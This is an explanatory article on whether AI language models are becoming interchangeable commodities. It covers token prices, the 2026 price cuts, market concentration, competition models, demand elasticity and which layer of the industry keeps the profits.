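# Forecasting AI markets and AI progress after models become commodities

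## What it means for AI models to become a commodity

Commoditisation occurs when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and choose among them mainly on price. Economists, investors and AI researchers disagree about whether this is happening to AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many models now do similar work at falling prices. Some forecasters expect thin profits for every seller, some expect a few dominant firms, and others expect one leader whose AI speeds up its research enough to outpace rivals.

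Electricity is a standard example of a commodity. A household cannot tell which power station supplied its electricity, so a supplier that charges more has little to offer in return. Memory chips are close to being a commodity because computer makers buy them to a common specification and can switch to a competitor's chips. Both products are still important. The forum post *Unit economics vs the singularity* points to the many large companies that sell electricity, oil and gas at profits of about 3%, and argues that AI could likewise transform the economy while earning its sellers little.

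### Tokens, models and the layers of the industry

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often shorter than a word. People who chat with a model usually pay a monthly subscription or nothing, while a business that builds software on one usually pays per million tokens through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given date. The developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters secret and sells only access. If a developer publishes the parameters, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough suitable chips can download it, run it and sell the output.

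Several kinds of company sell the same models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes creators, which train models; inference providers, which run them for customers; and aggregators, which offer many models through one connection. The paper found that in late 2025 some open-weight models had more than 20 providers, while most closed models had only one.

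The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, divides the AI industry into five layers: chips, cloud data centres, data, models and applications. Competition differs greatly between them. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the processors that run AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market, whereas the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Models could therefore become a commodity while chips do not. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur similarly distinguish models from applications. They regard raw model output as close to a commodity, but not products such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, around which a customer's history, documents and working habits build up.

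### Four tests

A product is a commodity to the extent that buyers see rival versions as interchangeable, switching takes little expense or effort, the price stays near marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit, here mainly the computing for more tokens), and no seller leads for long. In late 2026, cheap models and frontier models differ on these criteria. Much of the evidence comes from two platforms through which developers reach many companies' models, the marketplace OpenRouter and the gateway of the cloud company Vercel. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the inference market. The platforms' figures probably overstate how freely other buyers switch, because their customers presumably signed up partly to make switching easy.

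Buyers of cheap models seem to swap one for another. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Google's share of tokens on Vercel's AI gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while the share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose from under 1% to a quarter. The reversal was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. At the frontier, Anthropic took 65% of the gateway's July spending with 30% of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's. Buyers would probably not have paid that if they thought the alternatives were equivalent, though the ratio exaggerates the premium over close rivals because the comparison group includes a DeepSeek model at a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. Demirer and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet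 family drew demand mainly from older Sonnets and took little from other companies. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which discusses the same research, concludes more generally that demand for a new model rarely comes from the users of a rival creator.

Switching is easy in both tiers, at least for customers who buy tokens. On Vercel's gateway it takes a one-line change, and three in four of the larger teams altered at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that by November, models on Vercel had a half-life of six weeks. Some of these moves may be to a newer version from the same company, so a team that drops a model has not necessarily left the company that makes it. Switching gets harder once a business has built an agent (a model that uses software tools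 to carry out many-step work) into its own documents and procedures.

Outsiders seldom see a seller's costs, so it is harder to check whether price stays near marginal cost. Competition should hold the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it, since any provider with the chips can undercut one that charges more. Price movements fit that account. Weighting by usage, Demirer and colleagues found that open-model prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations and closed-model prices in 0.9%; most closed models never changed price after launch. Closed-model prices have become less rigid since then. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, described OpenAI and Anthropic releasing cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026. A frontier developer still has to recover its training costs, which a price equal to marginal cost would not cover.

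Individual models lose their leads quickly almost everywhere. The OECD tracks the best performance on sale at each price and finds that developers hold a place on that curve for only a few months. In September 2026 xAI released Grok 4.7 with its price for the performance as the selling point, and Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, wrote that competing releases wiped out much of the advantage within 24 hours. The data company behind Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) rated an open-weight model the best buy at 41% of price points in June but at only 3% by the end of October, so one can no longer assume that a cheap model is open-weight. The change looks smaller by count, with open-weight models making up 8 of the 19 on Village's curve in June and 5 of 21 in October. Companies can keep a lead for longer than their models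 do. Anthropic took more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month that Vercel had measured up to July.

### Whether commoditisation has happened

The claim that model developers have no lasting protection against competitors is more than three years old. Narayanan and Kapur trace its first prominent statement to a leaked Google document. The claim gained support in 2026. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that models have just become commodities. His evidence is a price cut of more than 80% on OpenAI's Luna model, a 41% fall in prices alongside a 50% rise in token use, and a drop in frontier models' share of tokens from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Narayanan and Kapur use economic theory to reach a similar view of the model layer. At least three companies sell frontier models that behave alike, these companies spend similar amounts to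 make them, and customers can compare the models on hundreds of public benchmarks.

By contrast, the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi found in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume. More tellingly, Demirer and colleagues estimated that a provider charging 1% less for a model sold only a little over 1% more tokens, even when competitors offered the identical model. In a textbook commodity market, a slightly lower price would win nearly all the sales, so by this measure even the cheap tier was not a pure commodity in 2025. Providers differ in speed and response time, and buyers evidently care about these differences.

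Some of the 2025 evidence is now out of date, however. Demirer and colleagues also inferred that buyers saw real differences between open and closed models, because open models carried under 30% of tokens despite costing about 90% less at the same measured intelligence. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models carried 78% of tokens by the week of 23 November 2026. OpenRouter's explanation is that only a few labs had models fit for long autonomous work early in the year, and that open-weight models then became good enough. If so, much of the apparent preference for closed models reflected a gap in ability that closed within months.

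Yet closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money on OpenRouter. The market looks well on its way to commodity status if you count tokens, as Tunguz does, but spending shows that buyers still pay a premium. People who disagree about whether models are a commodity are partly talking about different products. A fixed level of performance quickly becomes a commodity, but the best model on sale has so far not become one, because its developer replaces it before rivals catch up. *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, describes a cheap floor, a costly frontier and a line between them that moves in only one direction. It is still unclear how much work will continue to need models from above that line.

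### Five forecasts under one name

People who forecast "commoditisation" may be predicting any of five things, each with its own unit.

| Target | Unit | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Dollars per million tokens, at a stated quality | What will the performance of today's best model cost in 2028? |
| Number of sellers | A count, or an index of concentration | How many companies will take nine-tenths of revenue? |
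| Catch-up lag | Months | How long after a closed model's release will an open-weight model match it? |
| Profits | Dollars, or a share of revenue | Will frontier developers' revenue cover all their costs, training included? |
| Capability milestones | A calendar date | When will an AI system do a research engineer's job unaided? |

A forecaster can correctly predict that prices will collapse and still be badly wrong in concluding that spending will shrink. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, but paid usage grew 52-fold, so spending grew about 8.4-fold (52 × 0.16 ≈ 8.3).

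Rapid revenue growth does not guarantee profits. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects company announcements in which Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, rises from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. The company's operating losses for 2025 exceeded $8 billion. After the September price cuts, Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the financial-technology company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was reducing the labs' ability to profit. Mills reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told its clients that cheaper tokens were raising usage and total spending. Both can be right, because Kharazian was speaking of margins and Citadel mainly of spending.

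More sellers do not necessarily mean thinner margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the change from two equal-sized sellers to five. Meanwhile, Anthropic's price premium on Vercel's gateway widened from 3.4 to 4.4 times in one month.

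"Price" can mean several quantities. Demirer and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price fell about a thousandfold, measured by the price of what had been the best performance in 2023. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, because they kept moving up to better models. In Vercel's figures for July 2026, by contrast, the average fell 13.6%, but it would have stayed about flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the work uses, and agents use far more than people do. IMD notes that Uber used up its AI budget for all of 2026 in four months after a coding agent spread across 5,000 engineers.

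Dates for capability milestones are the least closely connected to the rest. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a business goal, and it could reach that goal on schedule but still earn thin margins if rivals soon did the same. The pace of progress does affect how long a leader goes unmatched, though. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if progress slows, low-cost competitors have more time to catch up, and the labs become more likely to compete on price than on capability.

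### The long-run outcome

Many forecasts concern the long-run outcome, when the number of sellers, their prices and their profits no longer change quickly. Investors have to consider this outcome too. When Peterson calculated the cash flows that would justify the 2026 valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, about three-quarters of the value in his main calculation came from after the tenth year, the period about which current financial statements give the least information.

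Narayanan and Kapur think both critics and enthusiasts of the AI companies are wrong to read quarterly results as if the industry had already settled. They expect the price of model output to approach marginal cost eventually. For now, in their view, developers are on an upgrade treadmill, because large training runs still produce better models and each company must spend more than its revenue on the next one. The industry will stay in transition until that slows. Extrapolating from any one phase so far would have failed to predict the next, since within a few years the industry has gone from building ahead of demand, to a scare over open-weight models that nearly matched proprietary ones, to a shortage of computing capacity, and then to a fresh move towards open models.

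The product also keeps changing. On OpenRouter, automated agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. By October 2026, the average agent request was about 24 times as long as a person's. Sellers whose customers change this much in a year have little reason to expect stable market shares or prices.

One company's AI might speed up its research so much that rivals never catch up, and the economics of interchangeable products would then stop applying. Narayanan and Kapur call this highly implausible. The OECD is more cautious and lists self-improving AI among the features that could give a model developer a lasting lead. Even someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapur needs to estimate when the treadmill will slow, because their prediction of thin margins applies only after it does.

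## How competition sets prices

Narayanan and Kapur base their prediction of thin margins on Joseph Bertrand's 1883 argument that two sellers of an identical product are enough to drive its price down to marginal cost.

### Two sellers of the same tokens

Suppose two companies sell tokens that buyers cannot tell apart. Each company spends $1 to produce a million tokens and charges $5 for them. Buyers want 100 million tokens and split their purchases evenly, so each company earns $200 above its running costs (50 × $4). If one company drops its price to $4.90, it wins every customer and earns $390. The other now sells nothing, so it can earn more by charging $4.80. Each further cut increases the earnings of the company that makes it, until the price reaches $1. The cuts stop there because a company that charged less would lose money on every sale, and one that charged more would lose all its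 customers to the other.

At $1 neither company earns anything towards the cost of training its model. That cost doesn't stop the price war, because the companies have already spent the money. A company that foresaw this would not train a second, identical model. Taken literally, Bertrand's model therefore predicts either two sellers that never recover their training costs or a single seller that faces no competition.

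Economists call the result a paradox because markets with two or three sellers seldom behave this way. Narayanan and Kapur accept that sellers can usually avoid it easily, but they consider model output an unusually pure case. They note that frontier models are similar and have similar costs, and that developers have no local monopolies because they can serve customers anywhere, whereas a railway was often the only one on its route. Developers can change prices at will, and competition from models just behind the frontier makes collusion unlikely. Routing software, which sends a request to whichever company's model the customer prefers, removes most of the work of switching.

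They also argue that AI companies can't make up for thin margins with volume. Estimates put investment in AI infrastructure at $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion in five years takes $0.8 trillion a year in profit, which at a net margin of 5% requires $16 trillion of annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion requires $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of world GDP.

That calculation overstates the revenue needed to recover the investment because it uses net profit, which is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment as it ages. A company with a 5% net margin has already covered that year's share of the cost of its data centres, so the calculation should use the margin before depreciation. If that margin were 50%, the revenue needed would be $1.6–3.2 trillion a year. But Bertrand competition would push that margin towards zero too, so the dispute still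 depends on how well the market fits the assumptions of Bertrand competition.

### What keeps prices above cost

Bertrand assumed that each seller could serve the whole market. Suppose instead that each company has chips for only 60 of the 100 units, and that no buyer will pay more than $5. If one company charges $1, it runs out after 60 units, and the other can sell the remaining 40 at $5, making $4 on each and $160 in total, so a price of $1 is no longer stable. Neither company would charge less than about $3.67, the price at which selling all 60 units also earns $160. Prices would move between $3.67 and $5. If each company had chips for only 50 units, both could charge $5.

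Frontier developers seem to have been short of capacity in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter loss, which followed a $974m operating profit in the second quarter, to computing bought on short terms. Revenue still rose to $17bn, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, noted that growth had slowed. Anthropic cut several prices that quarter, even though a company short of capacity has little reason to undercut rivals, since it would struggle to serve the customers it won. Competition therefore still affected its prices while capacity was scarce.

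Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4bn on compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which suggests how much capacity is coming. If the company must pay for those computers whether or not it uses them, it will be better off selling time on idle ones at any price above the small extra cost of running them. A glut could therefore push prices well below the full cost of supplying a token.

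Differences in quality also support prices. If both companies again have ample capacity, but one model is worth $2 more per unit to every buyer, the better model can sell for just under $3 when the weaker one sells for $1. Its developer can charge that premium only until the rival matches its quality. Real buyers differ in how much they value quality, so both models sell. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 people using models for search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those translating text paid $0.17.

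Frontier developers seem able to charge a premium, but it looks fragile. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that in early September American businesses were paying Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Prices rose when each company launched a new flagship model and then fell back. Kharazian, whose employer Ramp collected the data, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge was shrinking. The reported prices are averages across the models customers chose, so part of the gap may come from Anthropic's customers choosing larger models.

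Switching costs have a similar effect. If the two models are equally good but switching costs a customer $1 per unit in rewritten software and fresh testing, the current supplier can charge up to $2 before a rival at $1 becomes the better deal. Sellers anticipate this and compete for new customers with low introductory prices, which offsets some of the later profit.

The evidence is mixed on how easily customers switch AI providers. In the Microsoft Azure data that Demirer and colleagues examined, over half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave one of them more than 90% of their business. That could reflect high switching costs or simply satisfaction with one product. But in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Kharazian says that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another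 within a month. Anthropic's pricing of Sonnet 5 also suggests that customers switch easily. The company launched the model on 30 June at a low price that it planned to raise, but made that price permanent six weeks later. Developers are moving into applications partly to make it harder for customers to leave.

### How many sellers can survive

Companies order chips and data centres well before they set token prices. In 1983, the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that when sellers choose capacity first and then compete on price, the outcome can match that of Augustin Cournot's 1838 model. In that model, each seller chooses a quantity, and the price settles where buyers take the total quantity. Competition then lowers prices less than it would if sellers competed on price alone.

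Suppose buyers spend a fixed total *S* per year whatever the price, and each of *n* identical companies has a fixed cost *F* per year, mainly for training. Cournot competition then gives:

- price = marginal cost × *n* / (*n* − 1)
- each company's earnings before its fixed cost = *S* / *n*²

With a marginal cost of $1, two sellers charge $2, three charge $1.50 and ten charge about $1.11. Companies keep entering as long as the earnings of each of the *n* sellers, *S*/*n*², cover its fixed cost, *F*, so about √(*S*/*F*) survive. If buyers spend $100bn in total (*S*) and the fixed cost is $10bn, √(*S*/*F*) is 3.2 and three companies survive. Each earns $11.1bn before its fixed cost, but a fourth entrant would reduce that to $6.25bn, too little to pay for training. With a fixed cost of $1bn, ten companies survive.

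Fixed costs limit price competition. When margins become too thin to pay for new models, some company stops training them and the others' margins recover. A larger market supports more sellers, but customer spending must quadruple for the number of sellers to double.

Du's concentration figures correspond to about five equal sellers. In Cournot's model, each would have a fifth of its revenue left for fixed costs, but Narayanan and Kapur describe developers that spend more than their entire revenue on training. If these assumptions are even roughly right, the current number of frontier developers depends on outside investors. When investors' money runs short, either training costs must fall relative to sales or some developers must leave the market.

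The Irish economist John Sutton questioned whether *F* would stay constant as the market grew. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) he distinguished costs determined by technology, such as the price of a minimum-sized factory, from costs that companies choose, such as advertising and research. In a bigger market, a given improvement in quality wins more sales, so each company has reason to spend more on it, and its rivals must follow. If *F* rises in proportion to *S*, the ratio *S*/*F* and the number of sellers stay the same. A $100bn market with fixed costs of $10bn supports three companies, and so does a $1 trillion market with fixed costs of $100bn. Sutton compared food and drink industries across six countries and found this pattern. Concentration could fall to low levels in large markets for plain products such as salt, but not in industries that advertised heavily.

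The upgrade treadmill that Narayanan and Kapur describe resembles Sutton's escalation, in which spending on training keeps pace with sales. Sutton's argument applies best when improving quality raises fixed costs but leaves the cost per unit about the same. AI models only partly meet that condition, because larger models and longer chains of reasoning also cost more to run. The argument applies less well to buyers who have no use for higher quality. Someone translating product descriptions gains little from another $10bn of training, so many sellers can serve such buyers even if few can compete at the frontier.

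Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek had predicted much the same split in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023). They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, but argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several can. Training costs a great deal and running the model very little, so the average cost per token falls as sales grow. A company that makes several models can also share data, staff and research across them. Scarce talent, computing power and data make entry harder, as do first-mover advantages. Vipra and Korinek wrote partly in reply to the claim in the leaked Google document that developers have no lasting protection from competitors. They recommended that regulators keep the market open to entrants and consider treating the leading developers like public utilities.

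Their forecast has held up well for models behind the frontier but less well for those at it. In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear leader, and three years later at least three companies were producing comparable models. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight. That count includes developers of cheap models, though, so the eight don't all compete for the most demanding work. Figures from Demirer and colleagues fit the idea of a divided market better. On OpenRouter, the number of companies making closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers reached 75. The OECD also makes a more conditional claim that user data, customer lock-in and self-improving models may compound a first mover's advantage, and its sources include later work by Korinek and Vipra, from 2025.

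### The price cuts of 2026

Prices for closed models were stable for most of 2025 but fell in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the dates of the two companies' announcements. The main ones are listed below, with prices in dollars per million tokens. "Cached" input is text that the company has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and bills at a discount.

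| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | New, at its predecessor's price |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | New small model |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 80% cut |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | Cut for three months |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | Cached input 75% below Fable 5 |
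| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | Opus 5 cost 5.00, 25.00 and 0.50 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | Cached input halved within a week |

The average price per million tokens continued to fall in the autumn, dropping 21% in the month to early November, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Kharazian expected new entrants to add to the downward pressure on prices, particularly SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models.

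The timing looks like Bertrand's undercutting, and Woolf describes a tit-for-tat between the two companies, but he doubts that their rivalry alone explains an 80% cut. DeepSeek had launched V4 Flash in April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. OpenAI's own chart implied that Luna at its old price would have been a worse buy than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. Few of Ramp's customers have switched to open-weight or Chinese models, but a cheap substitute can hold down a rival's price even if hardly anyone buys it.

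Some of the decline probably reflects lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to run than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this. A price cut made to win customers reduces the profit on each token, but one that matches a fall in marginal cost does not. Anyone forecasting profits therefore needs to distinguish the two, which price lists alone don't allow.

Price lists also don't show how much a customer saves. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so cached input makes up most of its tokens. Woolf attributes 96–99% of an agent's token expenditure to cached input and infers that Fable 5.1's cheaper caching reduced the cost of using it by 70–75%. The saving is smaller if those percentages are shares of tokens rather than of money spent. With 97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, the same change reduces the bill by about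 44%, because output tokens cost much more than cached ones.

### Why measured declines differ so much

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. IMD quotes much steeper declines from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on each of six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

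Much of the spread in price declines comes from measuring the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A $10 model might score 80 on two tests, while a new ten-cent model scores 81 on one and 79 on the other. The price of a score of 80 would then fall a hundredfold on the first test and stay the same on the second, although the new model is almost equally good at both. Small models acquire some skills much earlier than others, so the price falls suddenly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

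Comparing price declines also requires knowing how long they took. Demirer and colleagues measured a thousandfold fall over two years for models of GPT-4's class, or about 32-fold a year. IMD reports a thousandfold fall for models at GPT-3's level, from $60 to six cents per million tokens, but over three years, or 10-fold a year.

The OECD's figure is probably so much smaller because an aggregate index also includes the many models that are not the cheapest for their quality. The figure also depends on how one converts benchmark scores into quality. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on an intelligence index may represent a different gain in usefulness from a rise from 60 to 61. If a price index is calculated as though the two gains were equal, its price trend depends on that assumption.

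Another measure is the average price corporate buyers pay per token. An index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and October 2026, to under $1 per million tokens, and Ramp's fell 48% from its February peak. Neither index holds quality fixed. The people Phillips interviewed attributed the fall partly to price cuts, partly to customers switching to cheaper models, and partly to the growing use of agents, whose cached tokens lower the average even when list prices don't change. These averages are the right figures for forecasting revenue, but they can exaggerate how much cheaper a given piece of work has become. The price of a fixed level of performance on a similar task is a better measure of that change.

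### When cheaper tokens raise revenue

Revenue is price times quantity. If prices fall by 41% and use rises by 50%, revenue falls by about 11% (0.59 × 1.5 ≈ 0.89). Use would have to rise by about 69% to keep revenue level. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price, ignoring the minus sign. Lower prices raise revenue if the elasticity is greater than one and reduce it if the elasticity is less than one.

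Tunguz credits both the 41% fall in price and the 50% rise in use to Ramp, but the two changes cover different periods. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* measures the fall in price from a March peak of $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68 in September. Its text doesn't mention a 50% rise in use, which Tunguz dates from July. Multiplying the two therefore doesn't give the change in revenue over either period, and the 11% only illustrates the arithmetic.

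Price and spending figures from matching periods show a weaker squeeze. According to Ramp, businesses' spending on tokens stayed flat through August and September while their token use grew. In October, spending on AI rose 1.65%. Combined with the 21% price drop Kharazian reported over roughly the same month, that implies businesses bought about 29% more tokens. Spending had risen much more among developers building on Vercel's gateway in July, increasing 37% while the average price fell 13.6%.

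People who expect cheaper tokens to increase spending often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's total consumption of coal. Silicon Data's index does not show this effect for language models because, as Phillips describes it, the index is a volume-weighted price per million tokens and does not measure total spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had pointed to the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 even as tokens became cheaper. The index's doubling meant that buyers were paying twice as much for the average token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models. By October the index had fallen by more than half.

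Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on use by comparing providers of the same open-weight model, day by day, in 32,539 observations from OpenRouter. Comparing different models would mislead, because better models both cost more and sell more. Their two main estimates of the price elasticity of demand were 1.08 and 1.11. At 1.11, a 10% price cut raises a provider's revenue by only about 1%.

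A provider that cuts its price takes some of its new demand from competitors, so demand in the whole market must respond less to price than demand for a single provider. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a general price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but they leave open a larger response over years, as firms find new uses for AI. They call their estimates preliminary, and there are other reasons for caution. OpenRouter's software automatically steers some requests to cheaper providers, so part of the response does not come from customers' decisions. In addition, a seller facing an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost. Companies that host open-weight models presumably have much smaller markups, which suggests that customers respond more strongly over months than over days.

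Token use on Vercel and OpenRouter grew hugely as prices fell, but better models and the spread of agents would have increased demand even at constant prices. Attributing all the growth to cheaper tokens therefore overstates the price elasticity of demand.

A price cut can benefit a single company even when it shrinks the market. Tunguz attributes OpenAI's rise towards $70bn of annualised revenue partly to price cuts that won back share from Anthropic. If every developer cuts prices for this reason, the gains in share cancel out and prices end up lower. Higher revenue also doesn't guarantee higher profit. Suppose a company with a marginal cost of $1 per unit lowers its price from $3 to $2, and sales rise from 100 units to 160. Revenue rises from $300 to $320, but the amount left after running costs, which has to fund the next model, falls from $200 to $160.

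The market's response also depends on a fairly small number of buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Their spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August and rose by 9% in October, to a median of $10,200 a month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

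## Who keeps the profits

Even if competition pushes the price of a token down to the cost of producing it, AI may still be worth a great deal to the people who use it. Value capture is the part of that benefit that a seller keeps as profit. In its October 2026 prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic estimated that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion in economic value a year. Lorica (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is not the same as the revenue available to companies that sell models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a full year, is $68bn, or 0.17% of $40 trillion.

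### How profit moves between layers

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 to have a contract reviewed. The review needs a model, computing and an application that fits how the firm works. The computing and the application cost their suppliers $10 each, and the model adds no further running cost. If only one developer has a good enough model, and many companies offer the other two parts at cost, the developer can charge up to $80. Once five developers have such a model, its price falls to almost nothing.

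The law firm keeps the $80 if the other two layers are still competitive. But if only one application holds the firm's past contracts, its seller can raise the price from $10 to as much as $90 and take the $80. A company that owned the only spare chips could do the same. So when models become commodities, model developers lose profit, and who gets it depends on how competitive the other layers are.

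The standard account is *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), in which the economist David Teece argues that an inventor's profit depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the complementary assets, the other things customers need before the invention is useful to them. One of his examples is EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner. It began selling scanners in the United States in 1973 and had left the business eight years later. Hospitals also needed training and servicing, which competitors such as General Electric were better placed to provide.

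Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied Teece's account to AI. According to the economist Joshua Gans's summary of their paper, they expected models to be easy to imitate, so control of the AI economy would go to whoever held the data and computing power. Large technology companies already held most of both. Gans accepts that models are hard to protect but doubts that anyone can tell in advance which complement will matter most. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes, and regulators acted on that belief. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when the debate began. It solved what turned out to be the internet's biggest problem, finding things. Gans says he has no idea what the equivalent problem is for AI.

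Events since then partly support both sides. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and its revenue reached $17bn in a single quarter, which is evidence against the view that incumbents always win. But it rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that nearly half its revenue also comes through marketplaces run by the first three. Incumbents can therefore earn money from Anthropic's success without having the best model.

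### Six earlier industries

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that had to spend heavily on capacity: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity earned thin margins, and many went bankrupt. Most of the benefit went to the businesses that used it. During the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years by Narayanan and Kapur's figures. Prices crashed and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of revenue as net profit, often less than their capital costs them.

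Narayanan and Kapur cite estimated returns of 15% a year on American railway capital up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. That figure includes indirect returns, so the railways' owners may not have received all of it. Later, capacity caught up with demand and many lines failed.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the two partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it hard to leave by selling managed services that customers built their software around, charging fees for moving data out and giving discounts for committed spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, gained a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a capital-intensive business can keep good margins only if it becomes more like software or faces very few competitors.

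Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades (gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers). Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: another copy costs nothing, customers find it painful to switch, and a program stays useful long enough to spread its development cost over many years. AI models do worst on the third. In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This suggests that Anthropic has to keep paying for new models. It doesn't show that a model loses most of its value in six months, because some customers would presumably have kept paying for the older model if Anthropic had not replaced it.

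Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, disputes the historical lesson, arguing that regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecoms companies could not keep more of the value they created. His objection is strongest for electricity, where regulators in much of the United States set prices to allow a permitted return on capital. It is weaker for railways and airlines. Many American railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1873, fourteen years before Congress created a federal railway regulator, and airlines' margins stayed thin after the United States deregulated fares in 1978. If Kshirsagar is right, AI companies could keep more than the railways did as long as their prices are unregulated. But success would make regulation more likely. Narayanan and Kapur want rules on interoperability and portability before customers become locked in.

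Six cases would be weak evidence even without this dispute. Narayanan and Kapur chose industries that, like AI, need a lot of capital, and four of the six ended badly for the builders. If these were independent random draws from all such industries, the true share that ended badly could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to seven-eighths. They weren't, so that range is too narrow. A forecaster who classed AI as software would start from a very different record. The comparison is more useful for identifying what protected the builders in the other two industries. Narayanan and Kapur rely on economic theory (the Bertrand argument) partly because they know people contest the history.

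### Making it harder to leave

Narayanan and Kapur think a monopoly at the frontier is unlikely, so they expect developers to seek profits from products that customers find hard to replace.

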